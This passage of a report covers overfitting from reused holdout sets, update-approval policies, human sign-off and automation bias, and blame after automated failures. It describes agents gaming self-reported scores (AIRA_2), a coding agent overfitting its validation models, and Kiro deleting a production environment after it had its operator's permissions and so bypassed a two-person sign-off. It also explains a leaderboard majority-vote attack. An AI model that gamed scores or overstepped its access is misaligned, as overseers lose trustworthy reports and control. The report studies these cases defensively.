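Similarity among the candidates doesn't change the average number that pass a fixed threshold, which is still 50 in 1,000, but it makes them pass or fail together. On most holdouts, none of these 1,000 would pass. On about one holdout in 25, more than half would pass because the holdout happens to suit them. The team can reduce this problem by comparing each candidate with the champion on the same items, because an easy holdout then raises both scores.

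Selection can go further wrong when a search uses a quick score instead of the result that matters. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares several ways of generating candidate transformations for image classifiers. It selected candidates by their scores after one pass through the training data, then trained the selected candidates for 20 passes. In one setting, the early and late scores were almost uncorrelated, and a brute-force search over thousands of candidates had the highest average early score but the lowest average final result. In two other settings, methods with higher early scores tended to have slightly better final results. The paper presents these comparisons as descriptive and notes that separating the effect of selection from the quality of the candidates would require retraining a random sample of the brute-force candidates.

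### When each candidate builds on earlier scores

In *adaptive search*, an engineer or program uses earlier candidates' holdout scores to design the next one. The holdout then influences both the design of candidates and the choice among them, and its scores can become far more misleading.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a contestant could exploit this on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle's public leaderboard scores submissions against hidden labels. For a yes-or-no question, the contestant could do the following:

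1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. Submit a final list with the majority answer of the kept lists for each item.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on the scored items, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. If the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, the best of 400 random lists would score just over 52%, but the majority list would score about 57%. With 1,600 lists, the best single list would score under 53% and the majority list about 64%. On new items, the majority list would be right only half the time.

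An honest analyst can get a similar result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Their simulated analyst took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. She then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout because she had already used the holdout to choose the measurements.

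### Revealing less about the holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called *Thresholdout*, lets an analyst check many ideas against a holdout without seeing it directly. The analyst has full access to the training data. For each question, such as a classifier's accuracy, the software does the following:

1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer.
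3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The software also adds noise to the threshold to hide the influence of any single holdout record. This idea comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. With high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

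To guarantee answers to 1,000 questions within one percentage point, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula in the proof requires a holdout of about 170 million records, or almost six months of the issuer's payments. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings than the proof requires. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) criticises both the data requirement and the need to fix the number of questions and the budget in advance.

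Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler and suits a competition. The leaderboard displays a contestant's best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats it by a set margin. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the contestant makes, so it reveals little about the hidden labels.

The guarantee covers only the displayed best score, which stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. The maximum error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an ordinary test of one model. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring an improvement of more than one standard error. This version showed only a small bias under a majority attack that they had adapted to it.

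A contestant with several accounts weakens the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to an automated search that ran 50 agents, each with its own best score, and let them share what they learned.

Renggli and colleagues' system, *ease.ml/ci*, applies this kind of reasoning to a company's promotion gate. The team writes a condition, for example that a new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one, and states how many candidates it plans to test. The software calculates how many labelled items the tests need. It then returns only "pass" or "fail" for each candidate, and requires a new holdout once the planned number of tests have been run. Developers can then use the old holdout for development.

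To calculate the number of labels, Renggli and colleagues count the possible histories of feedback that a developer could have seen. For a condition on one model's accuracy:

labels = (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

Here *N* is the number of histories to allow for, δ is the acceptable chance of an error anywhere in the process, and ε is the tolerance. If developers see no results until the end, *N* is the number of candidates. If they see each result, *N* doubles with every candidate, because each could have passed or failed. With a tolerance of one point and δ of 0.0001, testing one candidate requires about 46,000 labels. Testing a thousand requires about 81,000 if developers see no results until the end, and about 3.5 million if they see each one. NetEase's AutoLR ran more than a thousand evaluations.

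A third mode shows developers the verdicts but retires the holdout as soon as a candidate passes. Until then, developers can only have seen failures, so 1,000 candidates again need about 81,000 labels. This mode requires few new holdouts when few candidates pass, but if one in ten passed, the team would need a new holdout after about every tenth test.

| Method | What the developer sees | What is reliable | Labels needed for *k* adaptive tests |
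|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary holdout | Every score | Nothing, if the search exploits the scores | Proportional to *k* under the majority attack |
| Thresholdout | Training score, or a noisy holdout score | Every answer, until the budget runs out | Grows with log *k*, and with the budget |
| Ladder | Best score so far | The displayed best score | Grows with log *k* |
| ease.ml/ci, every verdict shown | Pass or fail | Every verdict, within the tolerance | Roughly proportional to *k* |
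| ease.ml/ci, new holdout after a pass | Pass or fail | Every verdict, within the tolerance | Grows with log *k* for each holdout |

The methods that need only log *k* labels save data by withholding answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a method that answers every question, and the amount of data it needs grows with the square root of the number of questions. The paper notes that no computationally efficient method that must answer arbitrary questions can do much better.

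Renggli and colleagues also reduce labelling by having people label only the items on which the old and new models disagree. If the models differ on at most 10% of items, each new candidate needs about 2,200 labels for a tolerance of one point. This saves a lot for a team that pays people to label images, but it is of little use to the card issuer, whose labels come from cardholders' complaints.

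A test of ease.ml/ci used eight successive models that a team had built for a contest in detecting emotions in text. The developer's own results favoured the eighth model. Under all three test conditions, ease.ml/ci kept the seventh, a choice consistent with the models' accuracy on the contest's test data.

### How much overfitting happens in practice?

The majority attack shows what a determined contestant could do, but ordinary contestants may do much less damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Kaggle had used 3,600 items for the public leaderboard and kept 8,400 for the final ranking. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the others, by an amount that chance could explain. If contestants had overfitted the public items, these submissions would have done better on them. When Blum and Hardt recalculated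 the rankings with the Ladder, the top ten barely changed.

They suggest as an explanation that a contestant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule. The 200 teams also made only about nine submissions each, and the best models tended to fail on the same photos. This is reassuring about human contestants with limited time, but an automated search can run thousands of tests and use small differences that a person would ignore.

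*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an agent that did overfit. The goal was to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks by running only 32 of them. A coding agent received the results of six models and repeatedly revised its method for choosing tasks and predicting the full score. After each attempt, it saw how well the method predicted each of the six models from the other five. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00. Six models are a very small validation set, and one withheld model is a small test, but the agent's apparent progress was clearly not evidence of a better method.

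Evidence from longer research tasks is harder to interpret. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses agents that compete in MLE-bench, a collection of machine learning competitions. It cites 2025 experiments by Toledo and colleagues, in which choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores, and to using the same validation set to guide the search and pick the winner. It adds that a lucky random split of the data can let a poor solution survive. But choosing by test score also selects for luck on the test, so part of the gap would appear even without overfitting.

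*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap between validation scores and true performance stays small in ordinary machine learning research, and connects this to compression. Dwork and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such a connection. There are few possible short descriptions, so a result that fits into one can't contain much information about the chance features of a particular holdout set. By this reasoning, a candidate that differs from the champion by one simple change deserves more trust than one with hundreds of finely tuned settings.

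### Small losses that add up

Small permitted losses, such as those allowed by guardrail metrics, can add up even if every candidate is tested on a fresh holdout. For example, 20 updates that are each 0.5 points worse than the last lose 10 points in all. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen in drug trials when researchers compare each new drug with the latest accepted one and require only that it isn't much worse.

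In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem while the US regulator was considering automatic updates under plans agreed in advance. A manufacturer proposes one new version of a diagnostic model in each period, and a policy decides whether to approve it using newly collected patient data. The simulations measure *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients the model identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it improves one of these and worsens the other by no more than five points.

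In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Any two successive updates therefore made the model worse on both. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the final sensitivity under each policy.

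| Policy | Compares a proposal with | Steady decline | Alternating quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; keeps the initial model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Reset | The latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The initial model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved model | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Reset, which works like an ordinary champion-and-challenger test with a margin, lost seven points of sensitivity in the steady decline, and its specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%. Baseline prevented these losses but did badly when quality alternated, because it let a good model fall back towards the level of the initial one. BAC ("bad approval count") did well in both cases. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a given period, so repeated attempts don't make a bad approval steadily more likely.

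The extra caution delays real improvements. When every proposal was four points better than the approved model on both measures, BAC's average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for Reset and 79.0% for approving everything. The policies that tested proposals all ended at about 80%, so the lower averages came from approving improvements later.

BAC also relies on a stable patient population. Feng and colleagues tested it in a setting where the new version was better than the old one in some periods but worse on average. BAC approved some versions during their good periods and ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the initial model if left unchanged.

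*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for changing data that adjusts how readily it approves updates. It runs several approval policies side by side, ranging from approving everything to approving nothing. After each period, it tests each policy's approved models on new labelled data and gives more weight to the policies whose models did well. The deployed system combines the approved models according to these weights. It can also abstain, for a fixed penalty, when none of the models seems good enough.

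If the population changes only a limited amount from one period to the next, the method keeps the average loss below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin. This limit is loose, since the margin in Feng's simulations was 60% of the loss assigned to abstaining. A version that drew on 12 policies still performed about as well as or better than the best of the four single policies in all four simulated settings, although the best single policy varied between settings.

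On real data, the method's advantage was smaller. Feng predicted deaths in hospital from ten years of records on more than 40,000 intensive care patients. Approving every quarterly update gave an average loss of 0.075, slightly better than the learning method's loss of about 0.08. In a second test, which predicted star ratings from the text of ten years of Yelp reviews, the average error of a model that never changed rose steadily from 0.85 stars to 1.15. Repeated significance tests did best, and the learning method came close. The learning method is therefore mainly useful as protection when nobody knows in advance which simple policy will work. It also creates a problem for an approval tied to a model file, because the mixture that serves users changes every period.

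### Protecting the issuer's holdout

The card issuer's best defence is fresh data. It sees about 12,000 new frauds each week, and once these are labelled, it can build a new holdout and use the old one for training. This limits how closely a search can fit any one holdout. Even so, with 12,000 frauds in the holdout, the best of 300 equally good scorers would appear to catch about one percentage point more fraud than it really does.

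The issuer can correct for this with a confirmation run. It screens the 300 candidates on half of the week's frauds and keeps the other half sealed. If the candidates are equally good and make independent errors, the winner's screening score will be about 1.5 points too high. The issuer then scores only that winner on the sealed half, which gives an estimate that is as likely to be too low as too high. If it instead scored five finalists on the sealed half and reported the best result, that result would be about 0.6 points too high.

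The sealed half stays useful only if its results don't guide the search. A separate service should hold the labels and calculate the scores, so that an agent can't read the labels or report its own score. The service can send the result to the head of fraud analytics instead of the search program, as ease.ml/ci does in the mode that hides verdicts from developers. The program then loses some information that could have helped it find better candidates.

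Query limits should apply to the whole search, including abandoned runs, because a per-agent limit allows more queries whenever someone starts another agent. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. Kaggle's leaderboard rounded to five decimal places, while the random error on 4,000 labels is on the order of a percentage point, so a contestant could still see nearly all the detail the majority attack needs.

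The frozen early model used as a baseline for detecting slow decline should score the same recent payments as the candidate. Feng and colleagues' results suggest adding the best of the later champions as a second baseline, since a comparison with the initial model alone would let the issuer lose all the improvements made since then. A frozen fraud scorer also gets easier to beat every month as fraudsters change their methods. After a year, a candidate might beat it only because the candidate was trained on newer fraud, even if the issuer's training methods had become worse. The issuer can check for this by keeping the old training code and running it on recent data.

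## Do human approvers catch what automated checks miss?

After automated tests narrow the week's candidate models to one, the card issuer's head of fraud analytics reads the report and decides whether to release the model. Her sign-off protects cardholders only if she is more likely to reject a bad model than a good one.

Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 candidates, 100 of them bad, and approves 99% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. She approves 891 good candidates and 95 bad ones, so 9.6% of those she approves are bad, compared with 10% before her review. Her approval multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. The table compares her with two stricter approvers who also pass 99% of good candidates.

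| Share of bad candidates approved | Share of all candidates approved | Share of approved candidates that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.6% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 1.1% |

Even the weakest approver stops five bad candidates, but she has to read 200 reports for each one she stops, and she also blocks nine good candidates. That could be worthwhile if a bad release would be ruinous.

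An approver who reviews candidates after automated tests also has to catch faults that the tests miss. In the earlier example, a selective test passed 855 good candidates and 30 bad ones, so 3.4% of those that passed were bad. If the approver catches half of the 30, the share falls to 1.7%. But if she relies on the same figures as the test, she may recognise only the 70 bad candidates that the test has already rejected. She would then detect 70% of bad candidates if she worked alone, but none of the 30 that reach her after the test.

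### Approval boards

Many companies send software changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves or rejects releases. *State of DevOps 2019* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), a report from Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme, drew on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

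The first result follows partly from how the performance groups are defined, because they depend on speed as well as reliability, and waiting for a board takes time. The second is more informative, but a survey can't separate cause from effect. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after trouble with releases. Boards may therefore be most common where software is fragile, and a board that prevented some failures could still show no correlation with the failure rate. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, also found no correlation between outside approval and failures. It concluded that outside approval is worse than no approval process at all, but that conclusion assumes the correlations reflect cause.

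DORA suggests that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes for larger, less frequent releases, which are riskier, and the survey data supported this. With an approval board that met monthly, the issuer might release a new input, a new threshold and four weeks of new training data together. If fraud losses then rose, the engineers would have trouble telling which change to reverse.

*Implementing technology change*, a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analyses more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The FCA suggests that many boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality.

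The overall figures can't show whether the boards were useless or excellent. The firms released about 68,000 major changes, which caused 2,600 incidents. Suppose boards approved all of these and rejected another 7,600, a tenth of those they reviewed. If the rejected changes were no worse than the rest, the boards did no better than chance. If every rejected change would have caused an incident, the boards stopped three quarters of the bad changes and no good ones. Nobody observed what the rejected changes would have done. Even a board that rejected nothing may have led engineers to prepare more carefully because they expected questions.

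Selective review looks more promising. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports on a consultancy's survey in which effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or failure rates. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* offers two reasons: reviewers who treat every change alike can't concentrate on the risky ones, and people far from a change may not understand its implications. It recommends that a colleague review each change during development, supported by automated tests, and that boards handle coordination and business trade-offs. The advice about colleagues applies only partly to models, because the colleague would have to examine the training data and test results as well as the code.

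### Approving one command at a time

Researchers can measure detection directly by planting a fault and showing it to approvers. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, which by default asked users for permission before running commands or modifying files. These approvals are smaller decisions than a release, although some of the commands change live systems.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful user would also have accepted nearly all of them.

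For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

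The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked only six of those, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the rest, perhaps because both tended to catch the same obvious dangers.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

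Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers worked in a mock environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject many of these because they prefer another approach, but they evidently read the plans, which they can compare with what they wanted.

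### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on it, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. At sign-off, the advice is the test report. Suppose the new distance input is empty for every online purchase. The head of fraud analytics makes an error of commission if she notices this but approves the candidate because the report shows a pass. She makes an error of omission if she never looks at the input because no test flagged it.

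Researchers can measure errors of commission by asking people for a judgement, showing them wrong advice, and counting how often they abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) attributes this method to a 2012 review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in its two samples. The experiment did not test for errors of omission, which are probably the greater danger when a report contains no warnings.

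The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had favourable attitudes towards AI. If the issuer's approver can accept a candidate with one click but must write a page to reject it, she has a similar incentive to accept it.

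Experiments with the public may exaggerate automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and those of the nine that did the same found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the other participants were online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly.

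*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, preserve human discretion, or require meaningful human input. It concludes that people can rarely oversee algorithms reliably, and that automation bias can persist after training. Most of this evidence concerns decisions about individual cases, but Green's proposed remedy applies before release. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

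### Why does scrutiny fade?

A conscientious approver may get little practice at finding faults. If 3.4% of the candidates that pass the tests are bad, an approver who reviews one candidate a week will see, on average, fewer than two bad ones a year.

An approver may never learn that she approved a bad fraud-detection model, because labels arrive late, newer versions soon replace the model, and fraud losses can rise for many reasons. If she rejects a good candidate, however, the engineers will probably object the same afternoon. She therefore hears about wrong rejections far more often than wrong approvals, and may gradually become more lenient.

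At 300 candidates a week, one approver would see about ten bad ones, but a 40-hour week would leave her eight minutes for each report. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes *vigilance decrement*, a decline in people's ability to spot anomalies while passively monitoring a system. Anthropic's study found that detection fell during Claude Code sessions, which fits this description, but the study does not establish the cause.

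Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that people who can only let a process continue or halt it may be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to intervene. Many sign-offs allow only these two choices. The approver didn't choose the training data and can't repair the candidate, so she must either approve it or stop her colleagues' work. If the report contains only overall scores and none of the payments the candidate got wrong, she may also have too little information to justify stopping it.

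### What can a person add?

Automated tests measure only what someone has decided to measure. For example, a candidate model might pass every test and catch more fraud by using the language setting on each cardholder's phone. Holdout results can't show whether the issuer should decline payments on that basis, but the head of fraud analytics can raise the question and refuse the release, even if no written rule covers it. OpenAI's testers similarly sensed a problem with GPT-4o that no launch test measured.

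People can also correct mistakes in practice. Green discusses a case in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

A person may also know what the organisation intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, an early version of its classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up some proposed code as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier has to infer what a request means, which the user already knows.

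Questions about purpose usually arise when a team adds an input or finds a new use for a model, and rarely when it retrains the same design on another week of payments. If the issuer sends the head of fraud analytics only the unusual candidates, she has more time for the questions she is best placed to answer.

### Giving the approver something to work with

Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. At the issuer, the power to intervene means that an approver's rejection must stop the release. Approvers would find it hard to share the aims of the oversight if their bonus depended on launching the model by a certain date.

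To understand the candidate model, the approver needs evidence that its developers didn't select. An analyst from another team could give her 50 random payments on which the champion and the candidate disagree, along with any labels that have arrived. She might notice that most of the payments went to the same kind of shop, a pattern that an overall score wouldn't show.

The approver should look at these payments before opening the test report. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI system's recommendation if they have to make their own decision first. Htin gives the example of a judge who records their reasoning before seeing a risk score. Adding an explanation to the report is less dependable, because explanations can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the system's output is easier than doing the task unaided.

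### Measuring detection with planted faults

The issuer can measure its approver's detection rate with a *seeded-fault audit*, in which engineers submit deliberately faulty candidates. These candidates should pass the automated tests, since the approver is there to catch what the tests miss. For example, the engineers could train a version that has good overall scores but declines most payments to newly opened shops.

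They submit this version with an ordinary report. They also program the scoring system to reject its hash, so that a mistaken approval can't affect customers. The approver should know that audits happen but not which candidates are in them.

A small audit gives only a rough estimate of how often an approver catches faulty models. If she rejects 12 of 20 faulty candidates, her estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If she rejects none, the rate is unlikely to be above 14%. Whoever runs the audit also has to count how many sound candidates she rejects, because someone who rejected 60% of all candidates at random would also be expected to catch 12 of the 20.

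Auditing an approver with planted faults can improve her detection. Adding one planted fault a month to the weekly candidates would raise the share of bad candidates she reviews from 3.4% to about a fifth. If the engineers tell her the answer after each decision, she also gets feedback that ordinary approvals lack. Her measured detection rate may therefore hold only while the audits continue, and only for the kinds of fault the engineers planted.

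If an approver keeps missing a particular kind of fault, the engineers can often write an automated test for it, since they already know how to produce examples. The approver can then spend less time reviewing routine retraining and more on new inputs and new uses, which are less likely to have tests.

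## Who is answerable when an approved model does harm?

A sign-off records the approver's name in the registry, so the approver is the easiest person to find after a bad release. They may have had little power to prevent the harm. A *moral crumple zone* forms when people hold someone responsible for a failure over which that person had limited control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person who works with an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, except that this protects the system's reputation at the person's expense.

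### Blaming the nearest human

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began but kept the reactor running.

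In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall, and the plane crashed within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. It sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news outlets focused on the pilots.

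Elish thinks the certification rules made the pilots easy to blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be faulted. A promotion gate can have the same effect. If every test ran as designed, investigators may find no fault except the approver's failure to notice a problem.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. But news coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. Uber settled with the victim's family, according to Htin, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

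Elish accepts that the operators' mistakes contributed to the accidents. She studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She doesn't oppose automation, and credits it with making air travel much safer. Some automated systems fail without creating a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The machine's operators couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish's cases illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is.

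### An approval that went wrong

Suppose the card issuer now builds its fraud scorers automatically, and an engineer has eight minutes to decide on each candidate. She approves version 57 after her dashboard shows that it passed 40 tests. The model has learned to decline half of the payments from cards issued in the past week to replace stolen ones. No test covered this because the test data left out cards less than a month old, whose short histories make some inputs unreliable.

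Customers make 1,000 such payments a day. In the 1% canary, the fault caused about five extra declines a day on top of the usual 20, which looked like chance. After full release it caused 500 a day on top of the usual 2,000. That was a 25% rise, and the issuer had set its alarm to go off at 50%. Staff took four days to trace the complaints to the model. By then the model had wrongly declined 2,000 payments by people who had recently had a card stolen.

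The approver knew that the tests had passed and that a program had built the model, but she didn't know about the missing cards. If the dashboard linked to a description of the test data, she could have read about the omission in a minute, and it's fair to ask why she didn't. But finding it could have taken hours if it was one line in a data-preparation script. She could have rejected the model, but she had no evidence against it, and a general worry about untested cases would have applied equally to the other 299 candidates that week.

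Unlike the Air France pilots, she was not in an emergency. She could have told her manager in any earlier week that eight minutes was too short for a proper review. If the approval form stated that she had assessed the model's risks, and she knew she had only counted passed tests, she is answerable for signing a false statement, even if a careful review would have missed the fault.

The gate's designer knew that the tests omitted new cards because he had left them out himself. He could have asked customer service who carries new cards and made the dashboard list every group of customers with no test data. He had a respectable reason for the omission, but it affected every candidate model, whereas the approver's decision affected only one.

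The manager who set the pace could have divided a working week by 300 to see how little time each review would get, without knowing anything about replacement cards. The manager could then have refused to send more candidates than the staff could read, though updates would have been slower and there might have been more fraud.

The issuer as a whole gains from fast releases and has the records of earlier complaints. It can also pay for the missing test and the customers' losses, which no single employee could do.

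Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five groups: faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Version 57 involved at least the first three, since the model was wrong, the reviews were rushed, and the dashboard hid the gap. An investigator who asks only whether the approver was careless would miss these faults.

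### Amazon's outages

In early 2026, Amazon and the press disagreed about what had caused several outages at the company. The outages involved changes to software and infrastructure, not model promotions, but they raised the same question of who or what was to blame.

The first dispute concerned an outage in December 2025, when a tool that shows AWS customers their spending stopped working in mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary of a *Financial Times* report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes and it decided to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same problem could have arisen with any tool or by hand. It also said no customers had asked about the interruption. The company added safeguards, including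 mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

These accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action after a person has given it too much access. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, an extract from a press report, adds that Kiro normally needed sign-off from two people to push changes, but had its operator's permissions. If that is right, Amazon already had a sign-off rule, but its access settings let the agent bypass it. "User error" may then be accurate, but it leaves out whoever decided that an agent could inherit its operator's permissions.

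In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document about the site's problems. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the later version no longer did. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

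Amazon disputed this account too. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. Amazon's denial of new requirements could still be true if the reset applied to all changes, including those made without AI.

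Outsiders have reasons to doubt both the newspaper and Amazon. The newspaper relied partly on anonymous sources, and Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has a commercial reason to blame failures on people. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses the company of defending its AI's reputation more energetically than its engineers'. He also points out that peer review needs people and that Amazon had been laying off thousands of them.

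The dispute only partly fits Elish's idea. Amazon attributed the failures to the users closest to them, but it named nobody, and much of the press coverage focused on the tools. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have, which is a design fault. Senior sign-off might have prevented the March error if the senior engineer knew the wiki was out of date. But approvers often miss faults, and one who approved the bad advice would have become the next person to blame.

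### Legal duties

The EU AI Act divides duties for *high-risk* systems between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Once these duties take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that assigned oversight to someone with no power to intervene would breach its own duty, even if that person worked carefully.

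These articles only partly cover the approver of version 57, because they concern oversight of a system in use and she acts before its release. The Act lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts detecting financial fraud, so the duties would apply to a lender's credit model but probably not to the issuer's fraud scorer.

Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 14 for oversimplifying human oversight. They also describe a trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. When a person contributes at many points, outsiders can see more of how the system reached its result but have more difficulty saying who was responsible. An approver who only accepts or rejects the finished model is easy to identify, but her decision explains little about why the model went wrong.

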